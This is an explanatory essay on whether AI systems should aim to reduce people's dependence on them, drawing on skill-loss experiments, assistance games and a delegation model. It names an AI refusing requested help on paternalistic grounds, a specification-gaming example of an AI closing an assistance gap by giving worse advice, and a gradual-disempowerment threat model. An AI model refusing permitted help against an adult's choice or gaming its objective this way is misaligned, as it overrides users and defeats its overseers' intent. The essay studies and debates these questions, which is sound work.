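# Can an AI system be designed to reduce people's dependence on it?

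## What it means for people to depend on an AI

People depend on an AI system when they can no longer do a task acceptably, or meet some need, without it. For example, a programmer who has been finding bugs with an AI's help may no longer be able to find them well after losing access to it. Some researchers think AI systems should reduce this kind of dependence, as a good teacher does with a pupil. The idea draws on research into education, assistive machines, and AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm.

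Suppose the programmer finds 90 of every 100 bugs when she works with the AI, and 50 of every 100 in similar code when she works alone. Her assisted performance is 90 and her unaided performance is 50. The assistance gap is the difference between them, 90 − 50 = 40.

Reliance is weaker than dependence. It means using an AI for a task, whether or not one could do the task without it. A colleague who finds 88 bugs alone and 90 with the AI may use it every day, so she relies on it, but she would do almost as well without it. The assistance gap is the simplest measure of dependence, but it is a rough one because it leaves out how good the work has to be. If an employer accepts 45 bugs found out of 100, the programmer with the gap of 40 does not depend on the AI for her job, though she does worse work without it. She would depend on it if the employer required 60.

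*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment close to this case, in which 52 programmers completed two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. Half could consult a chat assistant running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, and the groups differed most on the debugging questions. The 17-point difference compares the two groups' unaided performance. It doesn't measure an assistance gap, because nobody took the quiz both with the assistant and without it.

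Measuring people's dependence on an AI requires testing the same people with and without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested 124 people on a series of logic puzzles. Participants worked alone, then spent 20 minutes in which two of the three groups could buy hints from a simulated AI that was always right, then worked alone again. Predictions of each person's final performance, based on the middle phase, were too high by 0.22 correct placements per minute for people who had bought hints and too low by 0.15 for everyone else. These errors are small compared with final averages of 3.42 and 3.86, and because people chose whether to buy hints, the study does not prove that the hints did damage. But scores earned with hints did overstate how well people performed alone afterward.

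Researchers use words such as "dependence" and "overreliance" loosely. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners and defined dependence as building a technology into one's routine because it seems useful, efficient or necessary, which is close to plain reliance. The respondents mostly described "functional dependence", which leaves open how many of them could still do the work alone. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates overreliance, a single act such as accepting code with a security hole, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the machine replace one's own judgment and learning. Either can occur without the other. A programmer may wrongly trust a tool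 once but manage well without it, or depend entirely on a tool that never makes a mistake.

### Skills, decisions, comfort and whole institutions

Some people come to depend on an AI for decisions rather than for a skill, as the programmer does. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They describe users who asked it what to write to a romantic interest, apparently sent the text more or less verbatim, and came back for the next message, sometimes for more than a hundred exchanges. A person can hand over a decision and still be able to make it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone short of time who has an AI draft a public comment about a forest; the draft may misstate her views, but she could still have written her own. A person becomes dependent when she can no longer decide alone. This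 is hard to detect because, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, life choices and ethical judgments have no clear benchmark for a correct answer.

Dependence on an AI for emotional support can hardly be scored, because losing the AI leaves a person with an unmet need for comfort or company rather than a failed task. Sharma and colleagues rate emotional attachment on one scale and "reliance and dependency" on another. The most severe attachment rating is for people who no longer know who they are without the AI, and the most severe dependency rating is for people who cannot get through the day without it. Separating the two seems right, since someone can be very fond of a chatbot and still function normally when it is offline.

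A society can depend on AI systems that nobody else can run. Ibrahim and colleagues describe medical departments that reorganise their work around AI and reduce human oversight, and different organisations that share the same weaknesses because they buy the same system. Testing individuals could miss this dependence. For example, every remaining radiologist in a country might read scans well without AI, but there might be far too few of them to read all the country's scans. How well a society performs without AI depends on staff numbers, records and working institutions as well as personal skill.

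Dependence in any of these senses may be harmless. Sharma and colleagues mention people who gain GPS but lose the ability to navigate by the stars. They count this as a lost skill but not as disempowerment, because it does not stop anyone from seeing the world accurately or acting on their own values.

### Restoring a skill, keeping it, or building it

"Reducing dependence" can mean restoring a skill, keeping it, or building it for the first time, depending on where a person starts. Suppose a programmer could find 75 of 100 bugs on her own before she ever used the AI, and now finds 50 without it. If leaving the work to the AI caused the drop, she has suffered skill loss, and reducing her dependence means restoring what she had. A colleague who still finds 75 alone needs only to keep that level. A trainee who has worked with AI since her first day may also find 50 alone, but she has lost nothing,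 and reaching 75 would mean building new skill. The first programmer and the trainee can have identical assistance gaps, so telling their situations apart requires a record of unaided performance over time rather than a single measurement.

In medicine, deskilling is the erosion of a skill someone already has, and never-skilling is the failure to develop one because the AI did the thinking that would have built it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the two terms together. Mis-skilling is learning something wrong from an AI's errors, which leaves a clinician with a bad habit to unlearn as well as a good one to learn. *AI In Dental Education* associates deskilling with experienced clinicians and never-skilling with trainees, but a doctor with decades of practice can also be a near-beginner with an unfamiliar condition. Similarly, most of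 the programmers Shen and Tamkin studied had years of experience but none with Trio, so the lower scores in the AI group look like a small case of never-skilling.

### The proposal

The proposal is to judge an AI partly by how well people do without it. If two assistants each raise a programmer's score to 90, but her score falls to 70 without the first and to 50 without the second, the first counts as more successful.

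*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes a mentor whose student keeps returning with coding problems. The mentor eventually realises that the student is learning only to rely on help, and sits down to talk about practice. The paper argues that current assistants never do this, and that AI systems should optimise for long-term human capability. It supports the argument with randomised trials. In the first, people who had used GPT-5 on twelve fraction problems then solved 57% of three further problems alone, compared with 74% for people who never had it. The rule for excluding weak participants may have inflated that difference. In a second trial, which included a pretest, the figures were 71% and 77%.

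Two papers turn the proposal into mathematics, in ways that disagree about what may be traded for what. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, treat unaided skill as a constraint:

$$\text{maximise } Q_{HA} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{Q_H(t_2)-Q_H(t_1)}{t_2-t_1} \geq 0$$

Here $Q_{HA}$ is assisted performance, and $Q_H(t)$ is the person's unaided performance at time $t$, which periodic "AI-off" tests would supply. The condition requires that unaided performance not fall. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a preprint about personal AI agents, adds everything up instead. In simpler notation, the agent's score is:

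$$w_1 Q + w_2 G - w_3 R - w_4 D - w_5 C$$

The agent's score is a weighted sum that rises with good work ($Q$) and lasting growth in the user's ability ($G$), and falls with risk ($R$), harmful dependence ($D$) and cost ($C$). The user and the rules of the field determine each weight $w$. A big enough improvement in the finished work can make up for a decline in the user's skill under the weighted sum, but not under the constraint.

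Di Santi and Florida also define a "dependency ratio", the AI's performance alone divided by the joint performance. This ratio is easy to confuse with the assistance gap, but it does not take into account how well the person performs alone. If the AI finds 80 bugs by itself and a programmer and the AI together find 90, the ratio is about 0.89, whether the programmer could find 50 alone or 85.

All these versions of the aim concern handover, the transfer of a task or decision to people who can carry it on without the AI. The aim therefore differs from corrigibility, which is an AI's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down.

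### How an AI comes to have an aim

An AI can have an aim in the relevant sense without wanting anything. The easiest way to give it one is an instruction in plain language. For example, a company that offers a coding assistant might give it a standing instruction to offer a hint before a fix. Liu and colleagues gave their model every problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer. If they had also instructed the model to ask for the participant's own attempt first, participants would have received a rather different kind of help.

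Developers can also give an assistant an aim through training. In the usual process, as Sharma and colleagues describe it, a language model first learns from a huge body of text. A second model, the preference model, learns from human feedback which responses people prefer. Its scores then serve as a reward, a number that further training pushes the assistant to increase. Most of this feedback captures what people like in the short term, and a reader's approval of an answer today is weak evidence of what she will be able to do next month. To reward unaided performance, a developer would need to measure it in later tests without the AI or predict the results of those tests. Developers also train models on material that they generate from written principles, sometimes called a constitution, so instruction and training overlap.

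A planner's aim takes the most literal form, an explicit formula. The program predicts the results of each action open to it and picks the action with the highest value under that formula. The preprint's weighted sum, for example, includes terms for finished work and growth in ability. Suppose a complete fix scores 10 for finished work and 0 for growth, while a hint scores 7 and 2. If both weights are 1, the planner supplies the fix, which totals 10 against the hint's 9. If the weight on growth is raised to 2, the hint totals 11 and the planner supplies that instead.

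### Getting the aim right

Anyone who writes such a formula faces the specification problem, the difficulty of stating a goal so that pursuing it literally produces what its author intended. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. They also cite a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The assistance gap has the same problem. An AI with the goal of closing the programmer's gap of 40 could teach her until she finds 90 bugs alone, but it could also give her such bad advice that she finds only 50 with its help. Instructions and training rewards can also fail to capture what their authors intended.

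One response is to leave the goal partly open and have the machine learn it from the person. An assistance game is a mathematical model of that situation, in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it does not fully know and must infer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces such games to Fern and coauthors, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed them under the name in their title. A recent version by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, goes round by round:

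1. The person, who knows her own preference θ, takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds with an action of its own.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the two actions and on θ.

Because the reward is common to both, the assistant does well only when the person does.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She can make two items, and then a robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she acted as though the robot did not exist, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that took this as a sign that she prefers staples, without knowing how strongly, would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot correctly reads this as near-indifference, it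 makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own two items are worth 0.02 less this way, but the robot's are worth about 4 more.

Large games of this sort are hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* tackles one with around 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that in the long run earn at least about 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

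In the paperclip example, the person teaches the machine. Whether an assistant in such a game would also look after the person's skill depends on what she prefers. If she wants to be able to debug alone and her behaviour shows it, withholding a fix may be the assistant's best move. Stuart Russell, a coauthor of both the 2016 and the 2026 papers, has argued that in the long run people do not want machines to enfeeble them. If she cares only about the finished program, the assistant, which shares her reward, has no reason to teach her more than the program needs. The question cannot arise in the round-by-round version, because the person has the same actions available in every round, whatever the assistant did before, so help never makes her more or less able. The 2016 game includes a state of the world that changes as the two act, and a modeller could make the person's skill part of that state.

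## Arguments for and against giving an AI this aim

Few writers explicitly argue that an AI should work toward people no longer needing it. More argue that dependence on AI is dangerous, which is a weaker claim because teaching people to manage alone may not be the best way to avoid the danger. The best-known argument for the aim itself starts from what people want.

### What people want

Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. As in an assistance game, the machine has to infer those preferences from people's behaviour. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he drew a conclusion about dependence from this design. His argument runs roughly as follows:

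1. A well-designed machine does whatever best satisfies people's preferences.
2. In the long run, people prefer to keep their abilities and their autonomy.
3. Some help would cost people more in ability and autonomy than it is worth to them.
4. So a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help.

His example is a machine that refuses to tie someone's shoelaces, just as parents eventually stop tying a child's and let the child work it out.

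On this view, nobody has to program the machine to value independence. Russell treats self-preservation the same way. Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots a separate law requiring them to protect their own existence. Russell thinks the law is unnecessary, because a machine that exists to serve people already has a reason to stay in working order.

Some people want to keep their abilities. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see dependence on AI, describes participants who asked AI for help before thinking about a problem themselves. They worried that their critical thinking was fading and that their careers might stagnate unless they stopped relying on chatbots. But people who feel dependent may mind dependence more than most people do, so the study does not establish how common this preference is.

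These participants wanted to think for themselves but asked for answers, which is a difficulty for a machine that learns from behaviour. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) discusses this gap using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want. It also cites Brian Christian, who writes about AI and observes that carers often act against someone's immediate preferences for the sake of that person's wider good. An assistant built on this model of care would give more weight to a user's wish to keep a skill than to her request for a quick answer.

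One objection to refusing help on those grounds is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides a person's choice for her own good. Parents can justify refusing to tie a small child's shoelaces because the child cannot yet judge what she will need to know, but an adult programmer usually can. If the programmer has asked the assistant to hold back so that she can learn, it is carrying out her decision and the objection fails. If the assistant is only guessing that she will be grateful later, the objection is serious, because the guess may be wrong and she would bear the consequences, such as a missed deadline. Russell, who is also uneasy about this, asks whether far superior machines will treat humans like children forever. He suspects not, partly because children cannot switch their parents off.

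But people who can switch a machine off can also ignore its refusals. Russell accepts that well-designed machines would "say no", but expects that "myopic, lazy humans" may overrule them. He calls the result enfeeblement. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, because until now a civilisation could continue only if each generation learned what the previous one knew. Once machines can hold that knowledge and run the civilisation, the practical reason to learn disappears. People would become passengers on an endless cruise run by machines, and he thinks this would be very hard to reverse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar process in which each decision to delegate seems rational in isolation. As people's abilities shrink, they rely on AI more, which shrinks their abilities further.

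Russell compares enfeeblement to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person does what suits her and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose a country has 1,000 power engineers, and learning to run the grid without AI takes each of them 5 units of effort. Each engineer who learns makes the grid a little safer, which is worth 0.01 units of effort to every engineer. An engineer who learns puts in 5 units and gains only 0.01 from her own learning, so she doesn't bother. Yet if all 1,000 learned, each would put in 5 units and gain 10.

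The example is a problem for Russell's shoelace argument, though he does not say so. An assistant that serves one engineer's preferences should help her avoid the training, since that leaves her better off whatever the others do, but an assistant that serves all 1,000 engineers should get them to train. So whether the assistant refuses to help depends on whose preferences it serves, even if everyone would like a society that can run its own grid.

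Russell concludes that the solution is probably cultural rather than technical. He wants a movement toward "autonomy, agency, and ability", which he likens to a modern version of ancient Sparta's military ethos. He admits that this would mean engineering human preferences on a global scale, though a few pages earlier he urges extreme caution about doing that. The remedy is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine can find the aim in preferences people already have. He could reply that people already want to keep their abilities and that culture would only help them act on that wish. This reply works for the worried young adults, but not for someone who grew up with machines doing everything and never wanted anything else. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell suggests that grades, prizes and other rewards for learning exist mostly because society needs competent people, and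 that they might decay quickly once it doesn't.

Unlike Russell, Rousse thinks the greatest risk is that people could lose their capacity to care about things, which would be worse than losing knowledge or autonomy. Caring in this sense takes practice. It includes noticing that something matters, putting a vague worry into words, committing to a person or project without guarantees, and making and keeping promises. If an assistant drafts all of someone's arguments, she has fewer occasions to work out what she thinks. She forms her values partly by doing the things that the machine now does for her, so the machine can't simply discover them.

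Rousse offers a philosophical sketch without experiments, and it supports a somewhat different aim from handover. An assistant could help someone practise these skills for the rest of her life, for example by continuing to remind her to phone a colleague herself instead of letting their two assistants settle a disagreement. The assistant would never become unnecessary, and Rousse's account doesn't require it to.

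### Whether institutions still need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry less about what people can do than about who needs them. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed for their work and thought.
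3. If AI takes over that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. Companies that grow rich by replacing people can use the money to change the law, for instance.
6. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

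One argument for this aim is that people have influence simply because institutions cannot run without them. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep their support. If it lived mainly on taxes from AI profits, it would have little incentive to represent them. This could happen without an AI seizing power or disobeying anyone.

One objection to this aim is that depending on others has made people richer. Hardly anyone who drinks coffee can grow it, and this does them no harm. Kulveit and colleagues use the same example to explain why such dependence is safe. A customer can count on farmers, shippers and baristas because she has money, and she has money mainly because other people need her work. An AI that could do both her job and theirs would remove the need for her work, and with it her main source of money.

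One possible reply, from trade theory, is that even if an AI is better than people at everything, total output rises when people do the work at which they are least far behind. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 10 contracts or 20 letters, while a person can write 1 contract or 8 letters. If she stops writing a contract, she can write 8 letters, and the AI can replace the contract by giving up only 2. Together they produce 6 more letters than before. But if an hour of the AI's time costs £1, nobody will pay her more than 40p for those 8 letters, so she cannot live on her wage even though output has risen. She shares in the gains only while AI is scarce or if she owns a share of what it produces. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be plentiful, since a company can copy it for the cost of the computing power.

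People also depend on tools, mostly without harm. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to understand what to calculate and why. An AI may be able to do that part too. Dependence on an AI therefore matters more when the AI takes over the judgement that made people useful. It matters less when the AI does a narrow task that other tools could do as well, such as checking spelling, and in those cases the AI doesn't need to teach its users to do the task themselves.

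Still, people who can do without AI may not be needed. A translator could keep all her skills and find that nobody hires her. Her skills would matter if society decided to take translation back from AI, because someone would have to do it, but they would not bring about that decision. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent disempowerment, because firms that keep people closely involved would lose out to firms that hand over control. Firms and workers would also stop investing in skills that they expected AI to replace. An assistant that taught well could make learning easier, but it wouldn't give employers a reason to hire the people it taught.

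A short forum post that drew almost no response argues for this aim directly from gradual disempowerment. Its author asks what values would stop a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, from making people irrelevant, and proposes a kind of reciprocal power, in which the AI succeeds by making others more capable. The author reasons that disempowerment happens because capable AI makes human participation unnecessary, so an aligned AI should judge its success by how much lasting agency and capacity for self-government other people gain. Such an AI would not try to be indispensable, so the highest expression of its power would be to make itself unnecessary. It would step back as communities became able to run their own affairs.

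This is an unusually direct statement of the aim, but the argument for it is thin because it depends mostly on the supposition that an aligned AI would judge success this way. The last step is also doubtful, because making people more capable doesn't always mean leaving them. Someone with poor eyesight can do more because she wears glasses, and she gains nothing by learning to manage without them. Competition is also a problem, because if one AI withdrew, a company could sell people another that was built to stay.

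Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would lose influence so smoothly. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but none that restrains it, so in their account society drifts toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise and resist, and he thinks current trends could branch or reverse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

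Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure in one part of society would weaken resistance in the others. Jedlička gives good reasons to be less confident of that, though not evidence that resistance would succeed. If people do resist, their skills become more important, because a population that can still run hospitals and power stations itself can refuse an AI system, or give one up, and might be willing to accept the disruption.

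### When an AI fails or makes mistakes

Even people who are happy to use AI for everything have a reason to keep some skills. AI systems sometimes break down, and people sometimes need to stop them. Both are much less disruptive if someone can take over the work. People who know the work are also better able to catch the AI's errors. A safe AI should therefore help prevent its use from eroding these skills.

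*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the first part of this argument to finance, logistics, medicine and other critical services. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, but keep it running because it has no workable alternative. Backup systems, experts who have kept their knowledge, and tested procedures for changing over would make an interruption less disruptive. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) goes further, arguing that an override button is not enough unless the person meant to press it can still act alone, and that AI systems themselves have a duty to maintain that ability.

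Whether it is worth paying for people to practise working without an AI depends on how often the AI fails. Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI to send out crews, and regular practice without it costs £200,000 a year. A long failure would do £5 million of damage if the dispatchers were out of practice and £1 million if they were not, so practice saves £4 million per failure. That averages £400,000 a year if such a failure happens once every ten years, which is more than the practice costs, but only £100,000 a year if it happens once every forty years, which is less.

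The service could also arrange the practice without the AI, by running drills or scheduling shifts on which the dispatchers work alone. An AI might make this easier by passing them suitable calls, but the argument doesn't require it to aim to make itself unnecessary. The argument also doesn't require everyone to be able to dispatch an ambulance, as long as the service has enough people who can.

People have reason to keep their skills even if an AI system never breaks down, because they may need them to check its work. Anyone can see whether a repaired program runs, but finding a security hole in it takes much of the skill needed to write the program properly. If an AI became far better than any expert at some task, even experts who had kept all their skills would miss some of its mistakes. They might catch more by using other AI tools, but they would then still depend on AI.

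However, withholding help can lead to immediate deaths or financial losses. A paramedic who asks an AI for a drug dose needs the dose, and she can practise the calculation later, when no patient is waiting. This objection seems decisive in an emergency, but it doesn't settle whether an AI should teach at other times.

Ordinary work allows more time for teaching, but the time spent can still be surprisingly hard to make up. Suppose a programmer takes 10 minutes to fix a bug when the AI writes the fix and 30 minutes when it gives her hints. After fixing 20 bugs with hints, which takes 400 extra minutes, she can fix a bug alone in 15 minutes instead of 60. She is still faster using the AI when it is available and right, so the training saves her time only on bugs she has to fix without it. It saves 45 minutes on each of those, so she needs nine of them to make up the 400 minutes. If she meets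 one a year, that will take nine years. She may have reasons other than speed to learn, such as catching the AI's mistakes or enjoying her work.

### Building the aim in, inferring it, or setting a limit

A developer could build the aim into an AI directly, as the forum post proposes, so that it tries to make people more capable whether or not they ask. A clear advantage is that the AI would go on protecting people's skills even if they failed to notice that they were losing them, or stopped valuing them. The drawback is that it would treat everyone alike, so it would give a lesson in tax to a retired man who wants it to fill in his tax form.

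If the AI inferred the aim from people's preferences, as Russell suggests, it would fill in the retired man's form and teach the trainee accountant. That answers much of the paternalism objection, but the AI would still be learning from people it has influenced. After years of having everything done for her, a person may lose interest in doing things herself, and the AI would then correctly infer that she doesn't want to. Giving more weight to what she said she wanted years ago would help, but people also change their minds for good reasons. Rousse warns against systems that rigidly hold people to what they once declared.

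A side constraint limits how an AI may pursue its main goal without changing the goal itself. One example, from Di Santi and Florida's model, is the rule that a user's unaided performance must not fall. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) lists more practical constraints for limiting over-reliance and deskilling. An AI system should detect signs of excessive emotional or psychological dependence and activate safeguards. It should not penalise users who reject its suggestions, and it should require human participation at high-impact decision points. The organisation is responsible for some of the other measures, such as training staff and regularly reassessing how much they rely on the system.

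An auditor can more easily check whether an AI follows rules like these than whether it has the right aim, but the rules are blunt. A slow or mistaken human does the most harm in high-impact decisions, so requiring a person to take part makes sense only if it improves the decision or keeps someone able to take over. A rule against skill loss also doesn't help a trainee gain skill she has never had. The AI would comply with the rule even if a trainee who can find 50 of 100 bugs alone could still find only 50 ten years later.

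Of the three approaches, building in the aim has the weakest support. An AI that serves people's preferences well will already help them keep their abilities if they want to. If they don't, the built-in aim imposes someone else's idea of a good life on them. The power engineers are the hard case, because each would skip the training even though all would be better off if everyone did it. But they could agree on a rule that everyone must practise, and an AI could follow that rule without deciding for them what they ought to be able to do.

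## How help reduces the skill of the person helped

An assistant can reduce someone's skill without ever giving her a bad answer. It improves her work, so she gives it more of her tasks. She then practises less and does worse alone, which makes the assistant look even better by comparison. But if she practises enough to become better than the assistant, she has less reason to use it and gets even more practice.

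Researchers have tested parts of this loop in experiments, most of which lasted about an hour. Two of them have built a mathematical model to work out what the whole loop would do over months or years.

### A model of the loop

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe a person by two numbers that change over time. Her skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1 and determines her expected performance when she works alone. Her delegation, p, is the share of her tasks she gives to an AI. The AI has a fixed skill, θ<sub>a</sub>. Work done at skill θ has an expected loss of (1 − θ)², so a skill of 1 means perfect work.

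Two equations say how fast skill and delegation change:

$$\dot{\theta} = \theta(1-\theta)\left[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\right]$$

$$\dot{p} = \kappa\,p(1-p)\left[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\right]$$

In the skill equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) stands for learning. She learns faster when she does more of the tasks herself and when she has more left to learn. The term Δpθ stands for forgetting, which speeds up when she delegates more and when she has more skill to lose. The constant Δ sets how strong forgetting is compared with learning.

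The bracket in the delegation equation is her loss minus the AI's loss, so she delegates more when her work is worse than the AI's and less when it is better. The constant κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that her employer fixes the share of tasks she delegates. Only the skill equation then matters, and her skill settles at the same level wherever it started:

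$$\theta^{\infty} = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}$$

If Δ is 2 and she delegates 30% of her tasks, her skill ends up at 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54. It would have reached 1 without AI, so the help reduces her skill, but by a limited amount.

A person who chooses how much to delegate ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and total delegation. A curve separates the starting points that lead to each outcome, so two people who start out very similar can end up at opposite extremes. Huang and Vishnoi call this path dependence.

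For example, take two programmers, Ana and Beth, who both have a skill of 0.4 and use an AI with a skill of 0.5. Ana starts by delegating 20% of her tasks and Beth 30%. Both do better work at first than they would alone. Beth's expected loss is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.327, compared with 0.36 without the AI. Solving the equations numerically with the paper's default settings (Δ = 2, κ = 3) gives them very different futures:

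- Ana learns faster than she forgets. Her delegation creeps up to about 25%, but by then her skill has reached 0.5. From that point she does better than the AI, delegates less and less, and heads for full skill.
- Beth improves too, but only to about 0.43. By then she is delegating about 40% of her tasks and forgets faster than she learns. She is still worse than the AI, so she goes on delegating more, and her skill heads for zero.

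If Beth's employer had held her delegation at 30%, her skill would have risen to 0.54. Her skill suffered because she kept adjusting how much she delegated, quite sensibly, according to whether she or the AI did the better work, not because she started at 30%. In this model, anything that holds delegation down early on can put a beginner on the better path, including fading, in which teachers gradually withdraw support.

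A better AI makes the bad outcome more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.6 instead of 0.5, even Ana's skill peaks at about 0.47 and then falls to zero. She has further to go before she overtakes the AI, and she delegates faster in the meantime because it beats her by more. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in general, raising the AI's skill never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the low-skill end. They also prove that for anyone who delegates at all and isn't already perfect, some imperfect AI is good enough to lead her there. A better AI can also lengthen the period in which using it looks like a good idea, because someone learning without it takes longer to catch up.

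Huang and Vishnoi use the model to show what kinds of things can happen, and haven't fitted it to data on real people. The programmers in the model compare only results. Unlike some real people, they never practise out of enjoyment or fear of losing a skill.

The model also assumes that practice eventually makes anyone perfect. Its most striking result, that access to AI can make the finished work worse in the long run, depends on this assumption. Beth's work ends up as good as the AI's, with a loss of 0.25, while without the AI her loss would have approached zero. If the AI were better than she could ever become, then under the delegation equation she would move towards total delegation wherever she started. In the model she would be certain to lose her skill, but her finished work need not suffer as long as she had the AI. For tasks like that, the reason to keep the skill has to be something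 else, such as what happens when the AI fails.

The model's low-skill outcome is also less severe if people learn something from the AI's work. In one variant, Huang and Vishnoi add a term β for how strongly a person learns from studying the AI's output. Her skill under total delegation then settles at βθ<sub>a</sub> ÷ (β + Δ) instead of zero. With β and Δ both equal to 2 and an AI of skill 0.5, she ends up at 0.25, half the AI's skill. How much people actually learn from help is a question for experiments, and it seems to depend a good deal on the kind of help.

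### School mathematics with two kinds of tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. About fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions each. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on set problems and then took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

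The classes differed only in how they practised. Some had their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model with longer instructions that included the correct solution to each problem, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without giving away the answer.

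An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores of the pupils without AI and the estimated effect of each tutor. Adding the two together gives these scores:

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was modest, at 5.4 points or about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and pupils who used it did about as well in the exam as those who had only books.

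Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. The most common message pupils sent it was "What is the answer?" GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so it might instead have done harm by misleading them. However, the researchers found that pupils did not do detectably worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where GPT Base made reasoning errors more often.

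Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor held back answers and had correct solutions to work from, so the trial can't show which of these differences protected the pupils. It also gives no reason to think that GPT Tutor taught them anything extra, because they solved far more practice problems than pupils with a textbook but did no better in the exam.

These results also show a weakness of the assistance gap as a measure of harm. The difference between practice and exam scores is about 33 points for GPT Tutor and 15 for GPT Base, although GPT Base is the one that did damage. GPT Tutor has the larger gap because it helped more while it was there. (The practice and exam problems were similar rather than identical, so these are only rough assistance gaps.)

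Pupils did not notice any of this. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. If people can't tell that help is reducing their skill, they are unlikely to use less of it for that reason.

### Losing skill or giving up

Liu and colleagues found that adults did worse unaided after only 10 to 15 minutes of help. Their three trials recruited 1,222 people online. The fractions trial that included a pretest kept 585 people after exclusions. Unaided scores in that trial differed by six points, or about 0.2 standard deviations, which is similar to the difference in the Turkish school. The third trial tested reading comprehension. The 168 people in the final sample answered five questions with or without GPT-5 and then three more alone. Those who had used GPT-5 got 76% of the last three right,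 compared with 89% for the others, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

People could skip any problem without a penalty, and Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. In the first fractions trial, people who had lost the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for people who never had it. In the reading trial, the figures were 8% and 1%. In the fractions trial with the pretest, they were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

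A skipped problem counted as unsolved, so some of the apparent loss of ability may be a loss of willingness to try. Extra skipping could account for at most 9 of the 17 points by which the AI group trailed in the first trial, and 7 of the 13 in the reading trial. The participants also had little reason to persist. The researchers took the AI away without warning, and nobody earned more for right answers.

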